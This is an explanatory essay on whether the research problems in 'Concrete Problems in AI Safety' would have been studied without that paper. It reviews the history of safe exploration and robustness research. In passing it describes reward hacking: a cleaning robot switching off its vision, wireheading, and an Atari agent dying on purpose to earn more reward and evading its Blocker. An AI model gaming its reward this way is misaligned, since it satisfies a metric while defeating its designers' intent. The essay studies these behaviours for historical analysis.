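# Would AI safety's five 2016 research problems have been studied anyway? The counterfactual impact of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

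## The 2016 paper and how its effect can be estimated

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm that their makers did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), one of the field's best-known agendas, set out five research problems that its six authors thought were ready for experiments. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. John Schulman was at OpenAI, a laboratory then about six months old, Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford University, and Paul Christiano was at the University of California, Berkeley. They posted the paper as a preprint in June 2016, and OpenAI announced it on 21 June and Google on 22 June.

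Researchers have since done a great deal of work on all five problems. Some of that work would surely exist if the paper had never appeared, because researchers had already been studying parts of its list for decades. The paper's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the world without the paper, so every estimate of its impact rests on indirect evidence.

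### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Most of the paper concerns reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training by trial and reward. An agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller, observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its action from what it observes, and learning adjusts the policy over many trials to increase the total reward. A human designer usually writes the formula that calculates the reward. "Objective function" is the wider term for such formulas, including those used to train systems on labelled examples. A speech recogniser's objective, for instance, might be the share of words it transcribes correctly. A system's training distribution is the range of situations it meets in training and how often it meets each one.

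"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, which it defines as unintended, harmful behaviour caused by poor design. Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot. It sorts the robot's possible accidents by where the mistake occurs.

Sometimes the designer writes down the wrong objective, so that even a robot with unlimited data and perfect learning would do harm. A side effect is a harmful change to the environment that the objective neither mentions nor penalises. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster. Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way that satisfies the written objective but not the designer's intent. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess in an office might switch off its own vision.

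In other cases the designer could recognise a good result but cannot check for one often enough. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system well under that limit. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but put stray phones aside, and it would save the staff no work if it asked them about every object.

Harm can also arise from the learning process, when the objective is right but the robot does not yet know enough. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without taking actions that cause serious or irreversible harm. The robot may experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. For example, a robot that learned to clean on factory floors might use harsh chemicals in an office. Amodei and colleagues wanted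 such a system to usually perform well on the new data, and to detect when it was performing badly.

The five problems overlap. For instance, a robot could try to explore safely by asking a human before every risky experiment, but the human would not have time to answer, which is a problem of scalable oversight. A later paper can therefore belong under two headings, which makes it harder to trace where its ideas came from.

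"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" offers proposals and no experimental results. For each problem, it describes a few possible approaches and suggests some experiments. For side effects, it proposes a toy room in which an agent must move a block past vases that are rearranged each time, and is never told to avoid breaking them. For scalable oversight, it proposes a simple control task in which the agent sees its reward in only a tenth of the episodes. Any effect the agenda had came through what people did afterwards, and a historian can look for these specific suggestions in later work.

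### What the authors said about earlier work

Amodei and colleagues did not claim to have discovered the five problems. They wrote that safe exploration and distributional shift had a "sizable body of prior work", and they devoted much of their discussion of both to reviewing it. They called safe exploration "arguably the most studied" problem on the list and cited two thorough published reviews. For distributional shift, they drew on change detection, transfer learning, econometrics and several other areas, and said that a full review would need its own paper.

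"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes less earlier work on side effects and reward hacking than on safe exploration, and for these two problems it aims to define the question and suggest preliminary approaches. Most of the earlier work on reward hacking was theoretical, and much of it was about "wireheading", in which an agent tampers with the source of its own reward. For side effects, the direct precedent the paper names is an informal discussion of "low impact agents". Scalable oversight had more earlier work than side effects but less than safe exploration.

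The announcements claimed no more novelty than the paper did. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) said that "Many of the problems are not new" and that OpenAI Gym, the laboratory's collection of test environments for RL, already included some of them. Olah (2016) wrote in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that machine-learning researchers had already thought "quite a bit" about most of the five problems. In an interview two months later, published in Conn's *Transcript* (2016), Amodei said that the part on safe exploration mostly summarised others' work and connected it with recent advances in robotics.

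Authors have little reason to understate their own originality, so these admissions are good evidence. The paper's claim that few people had studied side effects and reward hacking is weaker evidence, because it depends on how widely its six authors had searched and which names for these problems they had looked for.

Amodei and colleagues suggested that the problems may have received so little study because a simple agent in a simple environment has little to break and is too limited to cheat its reward function in a dangerous way. They described three trends: RL was becoming more promising, agents and environments were becoming more complex, and systems were gaining autonomy. None of these trends depended on the paper. If their explanation is right, better agents would have made side effects and reward hacking noticeable sooner or later, and the small amount of research in 2016 is poor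 evidence that the problems would have stayed neglected.

### Existence, timing, direction and name

"Would it have happened anyway?" combines four questions. Without the 2016 agenda, research on how to penalise side effects might not exist, or it might have appeared two years later. It might have appeared at the same time but taken another direction, such as asking people what they would mind instead of measuring changes in the environment. Or the same papers might have been written with the term "low impact" instead of "side effects". The agenda would have had a real effect in each case, but an effect on whether a field exists is far larger than an effect on its vocabulary.

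Periods in which scientists lost contact with each other give some idea of how much the direction of research can vary, even when each group keeps producing good work. Matt Clancy's review of the empirical research, *How common is independent discovery?* (New Things Under the Sun), describes two. After the First World War broke out, the share of citations that went to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 percent, and the titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians built up subfields in which Americans did far less work than the number of American mathematicians would suggest. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had thought about one problem for 20 years before a Soviet colleague was able to help him with it.

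Changes in terminology can distort counts of papers. A search for "reward hacking" will miss earlier papers on wireheading and on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Amodei and colleagues listed both as forms of reward hacking. A steep rise in the use of the phrase after 2016 could therefore come from new research or from old research under a new label.

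The comparison also needs a fixed starting point, so it removes the publication and leaves the six people who wrote the paper where they were. Two of them had written informally about safety before 2016, and the paper's treatment of scalable oversight drew heavily on one of those essays. Without the paper, the essays would still exist, and the two people who wrote them would have had the same interests and employers.

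### What a delay costs

Timing is the one question of the four that allows some simple mathematics. Let A(t) be the stock of progress in a line of research t years after the line begins. Suppose that without the agenda the same research would have begun d years later and then grown in the same way. At time t the stock would have been A(t − d) instead of A(t). Adding up the shortfall from the start to year T gives the total loss, and most of the two sums cancels, because the late course repeats the early one:

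The loss up to year T is ∫ A(t) dt from t = T − d to t = T, or roughly d × A(T).

A speed-up of d years is thus worth about as much as having the final stock for d years, as long as A does not change much during the delay.

The same delay can look larger or smaller depending on how it is measured. In an invented example, a stock of papers grows by 100 a year, and without the agenda it would have started a year late. One paper available for one year counts as one paper-year. Over a decade, the field that starts on time accumulates 5,000 paper-years. The delay loses the 950 that this field accumulates between years 9 and 10, or 19 percent of the total. The rule of thumb gives 1,000. But the late field is never more than 100 papers behind, and at year 10 it has 900 papers instead of 1,000, which is 10 percent fewer.

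The percentage depends heavily on the period, and also on how the field grows. Over 20 years, the same one-year delay removes 1,950 of 20,000 paper-years, just under 10 percent, and the share keeps falling as the period lengthens. If a field doubles in size every year, a one-year delay leaves it with half as many papers at every date. Saying that the paper brought the field forward by a year could therefore describe a large or a small effect.

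The formula also gives every year the same weight. But safety research may have a deadline, for example if a technique has to be ready before companies deploy the systems that need it. A delay would then do far more harm than the formula estimates if it ran past the deadline, and perhaps almost none if it ended well before.

### Overdetermined outcomes

An outcome is overdetermined when it has several causes, each enough on its own to bring it about. Suppose two groups, X and Y, publish statements of the same problem in the same month, and either statement alone would have led to research worth 100. Without X, Y's statement would still have led to research worth 100, so the counterfactual impact of X is 0. By the same reasoning, the impact of Y is also 0, even though there would have been no research if neither group had published.

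The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, gives another answer. Each cause's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the causes could arrive. Whichever of X and Y arrives first adds 100 and the other adds nothing, so each group's share is 50.

Shapley shares always add up to the whole, which makes them a reasonable way to divide credit, but they don't show what would have happened without X. If the research in the example had needed both statements, each group would have a counterfactual impact of 100, because removing either statement would leave nothing. The Shapley shares would still be 50 and 50. A share of 50 is therefore consistent with a counterfactual impact of either 0 or 100.

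Whether the five problems would have been studied anyway is a question about the paper's counterfactual impact. An impact near zero would not mean that the paper was poor or that its authors deserve less credit. In practice, the second cause rarely occurs in the same month as the first. If Y would have published two years after X, then X brought the research forward by two years, and the formula for a delay applies with d = 2.

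### How often ideas arrive twice

For a century, sociologists of science have studied the empirical questions of how likely a second cause is and how long it would take to appear. The best-known argument is in Robert K. Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). From the many recorded cases in which scientists independently made the same discovery, Merton inferred that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a fair number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem.

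Two years earlier Merton had gone further and held that all discoveries are multiples in principle, so a discovery made only once is the kind that needs explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a post on a University of Turku blog, quotes the passage, along with his concession that a scientist of genius does the work of a considerable number of lesser ones. On this view, exceptional people change how fast science advances but not what it eventually discovers. Merton called the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible", as quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014). It is hard to refute because a discovery made only once can always be counted as one that a rival was about to make.

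Merton's condition about attention matters here because the 2016 paper gave researchers no new tools, but could have given them a reason to look at certain problems. If attention is part of what makes a discovery inevitable, an agenda may help make discoveries inevitable and, for that reason, later seem unnecessary. However, Merton thought that attention itself comes from social needs and from developments inside a science. The spread of RL into robots and vehicles would count as both.

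Later researchers have tried to use large samples instead of lists of famous cases. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched more than 40 million journal articles and found 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced their own most-cited source, meaning that later authors cited the new paper and stopped citing the old one. They then grouped papers that had displaced the same source. Breakthroughs tended to come in groups, but a few sources had far more successors than Merton's statistical model of independent chance events predicts. Li and colleagues concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable in the right intellectual conditions, and that funding, infrastructure and collaboration shape how and when they come.

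That conclusion goes somewhat further than the measure supports, because two papers can displace the same source without containing the same idea. Li and colleagues give the example of Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who both reworked Kurt Gödel's results, Church with a system of formal functions and Turing with an imaginary machine. They remark that science could have developed on Church's framework instead of Turing's. Their evidence suggests that somebody will answer an important problem, but the answer and the later direction of the field could still differ a lot.

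Rates of independent discovery are low for ordinary papers. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, summarised by New Things Under the Sun, 1.2 percent said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5 percent over a project's whole life. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a common database before publication, 2.9 percent of proteins had independent discoverers. If a scientist drops an idea and the chance of somebody else publishing it is 2 to 3 percent in each following year, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is 54 to 67 percent.

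More people pursue ideas that look important beforehand, so someone else is more likely to find them. The most popular group of proteins in the biologists' database had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance of a second discoverer is 10 percent, the chance that nobody else has found an idea after 20 years falls to 12 percent, and the average wait is ten years instead of forty at 2.5 percent. On Clancy's reading, the fragile ideas are those whose importance is clear only in hindsight.

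These figures apply only loosely to the 2016 agenda. They concern finished results, and stating a problem is easier than solving it, so statements of problems may well recur more often. Assuming a constant yearly chance is also crude for machine learning, whose tools were improving quickly. Still, the distinction between importance seen in advance and importance seen in hindsight is useful for the five problems. A company whose speech recogniser failed in noisy rooms could see that distributional shift was a problem without reading an agenda, but a researcher whose agents acted only in video games had much less reason to worry about side effects such as a robot breaking a vase.

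### Four tests

Four kinds of evidence help to judge each of the five cases. The literature before June 2016 is the easiest to check. A field that already had surveys, shared test problems and a growing number of papers would very likely have continued. That literature is weaker evidence that the field's researchers would have turned to the systems the agenda was about. For example, Amodei and colleagues pointed out that existing methods for making RL agents avoid rare disasters had not yet been combined with deep neural networks, the large layered models behind most recent progress.

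Citation lineage is the chain of papers in which later work takes its problem or method from earlier work, as its references show. The papers to examine are the first major ones in each chain after June 2016. If they cite the agenda, their authors knew of it by the time they finished writing. Showing that the agenda caused their work would also require evidence that they would have done something else had they not known of it. A team that was halfway through a project on reward hacking in June 2016 would have cited the agenda on publication as a matter of course.

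Evidence from other fields shows that a patent or paper can cite earlier work that did not influence it. People often add references to patents after the fact for legal or strategic reasons, a problem that *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry* tries to avoid. Independent discoverers also cite each other. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) studied the disruption index, a common measure of how far a paper makes its predecessors obsolete. They found that a single citation between twin papers could move the index from its highest value to its lowest. The ten landmark papers on which the index disagreed most with their new measure all belonged to simultaneous breakthroughs, either by separate groups or by one group that had split its result over two papers. A reader who assumed that every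 citation meant one paper had grown out of another would have been wrong about the independent cases.

A missing citation doesn't prove independence either, because people also share ideas in conversation. The 2016 paper thanks 29 people by name for comments or discussions, including Shane Legg of DeepMind, Google's other AI laboratory, and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. Many of the people most likely to work on the five problems knew the paper's contents before it came out.

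A later paper that mentions the agenda only in a string of background references is weak evidence of its influence. The evidence is much stronger when a paper adopts the agenda's definition of a side effect, builds its room full of vases and tests one of its proposed penalties, especially if the researchers had published nothing on the subject before June 2016.

The most direct evidence that the research had a second cause is later work by groups with no link to the agenda, such as a group that took up one of the five problems after a product failed. How close two pieces of work must be to count as the same is partly a matter of choice. The management scholar Michaël Bikard, who compiled 10,927 pairs of simultaneous discoveries, told INSEAD Knowledge that he leaves the threshold to the user and supplies four measures of similarity, including how often other authors cite the two papers together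 and how many months separate them. One reason such independent work is scarce is that once a result is public, people who could have found it themselves read about it and move on to something else. Independent work after 2016 is therefore strong evidence that researchers would have studied the problem anyway, but its absence is only weak evidence that they would not have.

Participants can describe what references leave out, such as who talked to whom, what a group had planned, and which results went unpublished. Statements from 2016 are better evidence than recollections from years later, when everyone knows which problems became famous. But even a researcher who accurately remembers that the paper brought them to reward hacking has no special knowledge of who would have taken up the problem in their place.

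## Safe exploration: a field that already had its surveys

Amodei and colleagues thought safe exploration was "arguably the most studied" of their five problems, and they sorted the earlier work on it into six approaches: using objectives that guard against rare disasters, learning from demonstrations, exploring in simulation, staying inside a region known to be safe, trying only actions from which a trusted policy could recover, and asking a human. They wanted researchers to try these methods on agents built from deep neural networks. They also wanted a broad set of toy environments in which careless agents come to harm, but in ways that a clever agent could predict. If the 2016 agenda changed research on safe exploration, the change should be visible in one of those two areas.

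### The field in 2015

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) appeared ten months before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and is one of the two reviews that paper cites. The survey classified nearly 40 works, the oldest from 1972, into two families.

One family changes what the agent tries to maximise. An ordinary RL agent maximises its expected return, the average total reward it collects, usually with later rewards counting for less. The survey reproduces a 1994 example by Matthias Heger in which one policy has an expected return of 311 and another has 310, leaving aside a small term that both share. The first policy can return as little as 44, while the second never returns less than 310. An ordinary agent chooses the first because its expected return is one point higher, but an agent that maximises its worst-case return chooses the second.

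Methods that optimise for the worst case often produce policies too pessimistic to be useful, because they give full weight to disasters that may never happen. Other methods penalise the variance of the return, but variance is a poor measure of danger. In one of the survey's examples, an agent on a grid earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and some squares end the episode. A policy that heads for the fatal squares as fast as possible reliably earns 0, so its variance is no higher than that of a policy that heads for the goals.

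The other family leaves the objective unchanged and changes how the agent explores, often with help from a teacher. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012), García and Fernández had already tested such a method on parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and managing a business. Their agent handed control to a teacher whenever it met an unfamiliar state, and otherwise made small random changes to what it already did.

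Less of this literature dealt with the agenda's problem than its size suggests. García and Fernández observed that most methods that change the objective aim for a safe policy at the end of training, not for safety during it. Some of these methods estimate the probability of a disaster, and the agent has to run into disasters repeatedly before the estimate is reliable.

Roboticists had a practical reason to care about what happens while a robot is learning. Pecka, a roboticist in Prague, wrote an overview of safe exploration techniques with Tomas Svoboda in 2014, and followed it with papers on exploration in unstructured environments and on controlling a robot's flippers under safety constraints. His thesis proposal, *Safe Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that common RL algorithms assume an agent can always return to an earlier state or restart, but a robot in the field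 can't count on being able to do either.

### A limit on expected cost

The formal tool that connects this older work to deep RL is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an RL task. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds one or more costs and sets a limit on each. Eitan Altman wrote about such processes in 1992, and his 1999 book is a standard reference. If J(π) is the expected return of a policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost and d is the limit, the task is to

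choose π to maximise J(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Suppose a risky policy has an expected reward of 10 and an expected cost of 0.3, a safe policy has a reward of 6 and a cost of 0, and the limit on expected cost is 0.1. The risky policy alone breaks the limit, so the agent does best by choosing between the two at random at the start of each episode. If it picks the risky policy with probability p, its expected cost is 0.3p, so p can be at most one third. At that probability, its expected reward is 1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 6, or about 7.33, compared with 6 for the safe policy alone.

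A designer might instead give an ordinary agent a penalty of λ for each unit of cost. The risky policy would then score 10 − 0.3λ, against 6 for the safe one. The agent would always take the risk if λ were below about 13.3, and never if it were above. The designer would have to find that value by trial and error, and even there the agent would have no reason to prefer the one-third mix. A limit is easier to choose because people can state it directly, for example as a number of crashes per thousand flights.

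However, the limit applies to an average. If the cost in the example is the chance of a crash, the agent still crashes in one episode out of ten. García and Fernández complained in 2015 that constrained methods do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term and depend on somebody choosing the right threshold. They thought exploring only among safe policies was the natural solution, but that many such problems were computationally intractable. Constrained RL had still found practical uses. Naoki Abe and colleagues reported in 2010 on a system that New York State's tax department had deployed to improve its collections under legal, business and resource constraints.

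### Reversible actions and safe tuning

Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel used a different kind of constraint in 2012. Their agent considered only policies that would let it return to its starting state with a probability set by the user. A crashed helicopter can't take off again, so this rule excludes crashes even if nobody has listed them as forbidden. Among the allowed policies, the agent still looked for novelty, and it received a larger bonus for moves that would reveal more unknown states nearby. Amodei and colleagues cited this work and named its simulated Mars rovers as a partial example of the test environments they wanted.

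An agent that follows this rule can still do harm. A rover, for example, could damage another rover and still drive home. The rule protects the agent's ability to continue, which matters much more for a robot on Mars than for a cleaning robot in an office full of people.

In February 2016, four months before the agenda, Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues published a method for safe Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best settings of a system in few trials by fitting a statistical model to the results so far and using it to choose the next trial. Their version treats safety and performance as separate functions and tries to satisfy the safety constraints with high probability at every trial. Yanan Sui, Andreas Krause and two colleagues had already presented a method for safe exploration with such models at a machine-learning conference in July 2015. Krause's group at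 ETH Zurich was still working on the subject in 2019, when it produced the doctoral thesis *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Deep-network versions followed soon after the agenda. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented what it described as the first general-purpose algorithm of its type guaranteed to come close to satisfying its constraints at every step of training. Earlier methods guaranteed this only for the finished policy, or worked only for simpler kinds of policy.

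At each step, their algorithm, CPO, runs the current policy and uses the results to estimate how small changes to the network would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change with the highest estimated reward that keeps the estimated cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. The policies must be close because the estimates are reliable only near the policy that produced the data. If a bad step has already broken the limit, CPO makes a change solely to reduce the cost. The idea of limiting each step this way came from trust region policy optimization, a 2015 algorithm by Abbeel, John Schulman and others. Schulman later co-wrote the agenda.

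Achiam and colleagues also proved a bound on how badly one update can break the limit:

J_C ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

Here δ is the largest policy update the algorithm may make, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much the next time step counts relative to the present one. ε is the largest change in expected cost, across all states, from choosing one action with the new policy instead of the old one. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε. A bound this loose guarantees little about a real robot, so the experiments are better evidence.

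The experiments used a simulated point mass, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. In one task, the agent earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a zone narrower than the circle. In the other, it collected green apples and had to avoid red bombs. CPO kept the cost near its limit in every environment. A rival method that adjusts its penalty gradually usually met the limit in the end, but it often overshot or overcorrected first. Fixed penalties behaved much as in the invented example above. When the four-legged robot ran in circles, a penalty of 1 led to very high costs, and a penalty of 5 stopped the robot from learning to earn reward.

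The main text of *Constrained Policy Optimization* cites the agenda once, alongside Moldovan and Abbeel, for the claim that safe exploration matters in places such as factories. Achiam and colleagues cite García and Fernández's 2015 survey for an overview of safety in RL, and Altman for the theory of constraints. That survey already included work by two of the paper's four authors, Abbeel's with Moldovan and Aviv Tamar's on a method that caps the variance of the return. The project's funders included a secure-computing research team, Siemens, and Berkeley Deep Drive, a centre for self-driving research.

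The acknowledgements thank Peter Chen, who "independently and concurrently derived an equivalent policy improvement bound". Independent discovery is rare for ordinary papers, so a second derivation of the central theorem suggests that anyone working on deep RL at the time could have derived it. It doesn't show that Chen would have built a constrained algorithm. Abbeel also worked at OpenAI, as did Schulman, and may well have discussed the agenda there. Still, without the agenda he would have had the same earlier work on safe exploration, the same algorithm to build on and the same interest in robots.

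### A human who blocks the agent

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) aims for an agent that learns without causing a single catastrophe, a stricter standard than a limit on average cost. A human watches the agent play a video game and blocks each catastrophic action before it takes effect, substituting a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learns to imitate the human's decisions. After about four and a half hours, the Blocker permanently replaces the human.

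The experiments used three Atari games, each with its own catastrophe. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in every game. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting the agent's own defences. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, the Blocker reduced deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

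Penalties without blocking never reduced new catastrophes to zero. An agent that had learned to avoid the forbidden area in Pong stopped receiving examples of it, gradually forgot the penalty and tried to enter again. Attempts fell from 0.012 per episode to 0.003 when Saunders and colleagues switched off further learning, and to zero when the agent also stopped choosing its actions partly at random.

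The failure in Road Runner had another cause. An agent can score more in that game by dying at the right moment and replaying the easy first level. After 16 million frames, one agent found a way to die that an early Blocker did not recognise, by waiting for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training data, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

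Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time the scheme needs:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong these numbers were 0.8, 166 and 120, which gives about four and a half hours. But an agent that has learned to avoid the forbidden area attempts a catastrophe only once in about 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples from it would take 110 days. A more careful agent therefore takes longer to supervise, at least until somebody finds a way to search for the dangerous cases directly.

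Amodei and colleagues had predicted that human time would run short, and that an agent would need to judge for itself which actions were worth asking about. Saunders and colleagues' project matches this closely enough that the agenda may have shaped it. But García and Fernández had already listed constant monitoring by a teacher as a drawback in 2015, and Saunders and colleagues cite the agenda only for distributional shift, which the Blocker has to withstand. Part of their funding came from a Future of Life Institute grant with a 2015 number. The institute funds research on the risks of advanced technology, so the team probably had support for some kind of safety research before the agenda existed.

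Other researchers cited the result. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) presents it as a recent use of human intervention for safe RL, and *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) still cites it. But *UniIntervene++* (2026), a robotics paper that gives much of the human's role to a second learning agent, traces the principle of human takeover further back, to DAgger, a 2011 method in which an expert shows a learner what to do in the situations it gets itself into.

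### Who was already heading for deep networks

García and Fernández included neither of the agenda's two requests in their discussion of open issues. They asked for measures of risk that would work in any domain, ways to detect immediate and long-term danger together, and better learned models of the environment. This suggests that the agenda added something to the field's own list of open problems. But García and Fernández submitted their survey in December 2013, more than a year before *Nature* published the best-known early success of deep RL, an agent that learned to play Atari games. They also knew that existing methods struggled with large problems, and deep networks soon became the usual tool for those.

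Several other groups combined safety with deep RL within six months of the agenda. In October 2016, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues proposed a system for self-driving cars in which a neural network learns what the car should try to do, while a non-learning planner enforces safety. In November, Zachary Lipton and colleagues posted a method that gives agents an "intrinsic fear" of rare catastrophes. In December, Bar Hilleli and Ran El-Yaniv posted work on training robots under human supervision. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions* describes their scheme as similar to the Blocker, with a classifier that learns from a human to detect unsafe states and a safe policy that then takes control.

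Six months is long enough to write a machine-learning paper from scratch, so the dates alone can't show that these groups worked independently of the agenda. The subject matter is stronger evidence, because a company that wants to train a self-driving car has to stop it from crashing whether or not anyone has published a list of safety problems. People could clearly see in advance that safe exploration mattered for robots and vehicles. The agenda might have brought some deep-network versions forward by a few months, but it is hard to find a result here that plausibly depended on it.

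Later surveys give a similar picture. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) started from the 2015 survey and aimed to cover the algorithms that had appeared since. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) said that safe control had a long history while safe RL was still at an early stage, and attributed the demand for safe RL to uses such as driving and robotics.

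In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 AI safety papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The papers on safe reinforcement learning formed a distinct group, concerned mainly with controlling agents under constraints, and the reviewers compared their methods to control theory. They also found that the yearly number of AI safety papers overall had grown since 2016, which they assumed was partly due to the spread of deep learning. "Concrete Problems" came out the same year, so we can't tell from the timing whether it or deep learning caused the growth.

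### A shared set of tests

The agenda more plausibly influenced how researchers tested their methods. In 2017, each group was inventing its own tests. Achiam and colleagues had simulated agents run in circles or collect apples while avoiding bombs, while Saunders and colleagues declared parts of Atari games off limits. The tasks were too different to compare the methods' safety. Later that year, DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of very simple environments, included a safe-exploration task. In 2019, Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei released Safety Gym, a collection of simulated environments for comparing deep RL agents on safe exploration.

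Safety Gym is close to what was proposed in the agenda, and Amodei co-wrote both. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list a benchmark for safe exploration in deep RL, evidently Safety Gym, as one of two influential works on unsafe exploration, chosen by citation count. Yang tested constrained RL algorithms in Safety Gym's environments for a 2023 doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology.

Amodei's part in both works makes the link between them easy to see, but weaker as evidence of the paper's own effect. Without the agenda, he would have had the same interest in safety and Achiam would still have needed a fair way to compare CPO with its rivals, so the two could have built much the same benchmark. The agenda might have mattered more to people who did not know Amodei or his coauthors, who could have learned from it that a common test was worth building or using. Even so, by 2019 there were enough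 competing algorithms that some group would probably have built a benchmark within a few years, perhaps with a narrower range of hazards.

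## Distributional shift and robustness: large literatures with their own momentum

Any company whose model receives unfamiliar data has to deal with distributional shift, so the problem had commercial importance long before deep RL did. Much of the best-known research before 2016 was on making models perform well on new data. Amodei and colleagues also wanted models to detect their own failures, and the agenda's influence is clearest in research on that goal.

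### Dataset shift before 2016

In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira published a method for dealing with covariate shift, in which some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the right answer to each stays the same. Let p₀(x) be the frequency of input x in the training distribution and p*(x) its frequency in use.

Suppose a speech recogniser handles quiet and noisy recordings. Quiet recordings make up 90 percent of the training distribution but only half of what the system receives in use. Its error rate is 2 percent on quiet recordings and 30 percent on noisy ones. Its overall error rate is therefore

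0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8% in training, and

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16% in use.

The recogniser is the same in both cases, but it makes more than three times as many mistakes in use.

Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x). Here a quiet recording gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a noisy one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Suppose an engineer tests the recogniser on 1,000 recordings from the training distribution, and it makes 18 errors on the 900 quiet ones and 30 on the 100 noisy ones. The weighted number of errors is 18 × (0.5/0.9) + 30 × 5, or 160 in 1,000, which is the correct 16 percent. The engineer needs to know how common noise is in the new setting, but doesn't need any transcripts from it. The same weights can be used in training, so that a mistake on a noisy recording counts nine times as much as a mistake on a quiet one.

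The method works badly when the two distributions are far apart. If only one of the 1,000 test recordings were noisy, it would get a weight of 500. The estimated error rate would be about 1 percent if the recogniser got that recording right and 51 percent if it didn't. Amodei and colleagues raised this objection and also pointed out that nobody can test the covariate shift assumption without labelled data from the new setting. If the assumption is false, the engineer gets a wrong estimate without any warning.

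By 2009 there was enough research of this kind to fill an edited volume, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, which the agenda cites along with Shimodaira's paper. A neighbouring field, domain adaptation, studied how to move a model from a "source" domain with plenty of labels to a "target" domain with few or none. In 2010 Shai Ben-David and five colleagues published a theory of when this can work. For any classifier from a given family, they proved that

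target error ≤ source error + D + λ.

Two classifiers from the family may disagree more often in one domain than in the other. D is the largest such difference for any pair, and researchers can estimate it without labels. λ is the smallest combined error that any one classifier in the family could achieve on the two domains. If the source error is 5 percent, D is 10 percent and λ is 3 percent, the target error is at most 18 percent. Estimating λ requires target labels, so this theory also depends on something the engineer usually can't check.

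Domain-adversarial networks, which Hana Ajakan and colleagues introduced in 2014, are designed to make D small. One part of the network learns to label the inputs, and another learns to identify which domain each input came from. The shared layers learn features that make the first part more accurate and the second less accurate. Amodei and colleagues cited this paper too, but in their discussion of reward hacking, where they suggested a similar technique for hiding from an agent how its reward is calculated.

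"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" favoured methods that make fewer assumptions about the data. It recommended tools from econometrics that model only some aspects of a distribution, and work on estimating a model's error rate from unlabelled data. One way to estimate that rate is to measure how often classifiers agree. Suppose two classifiers choose between two labels, have the same error rate e and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². If they agree on 82 percent of unlabelled inputs and are better than chance, each has an error rate of 10 percent.

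Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", was already working on such estimates with Percy Liang at Stanford. "Concrete Problems" also cites a 1979 paper on a related method. This research began before the agenda was published and would very likely have continued without it.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Research on such inputs grew partly out of computer security. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues showed how an attacker could get malicious PDF files past a learned detector. Later that year, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for people to notice could make deep networks misclassify images.

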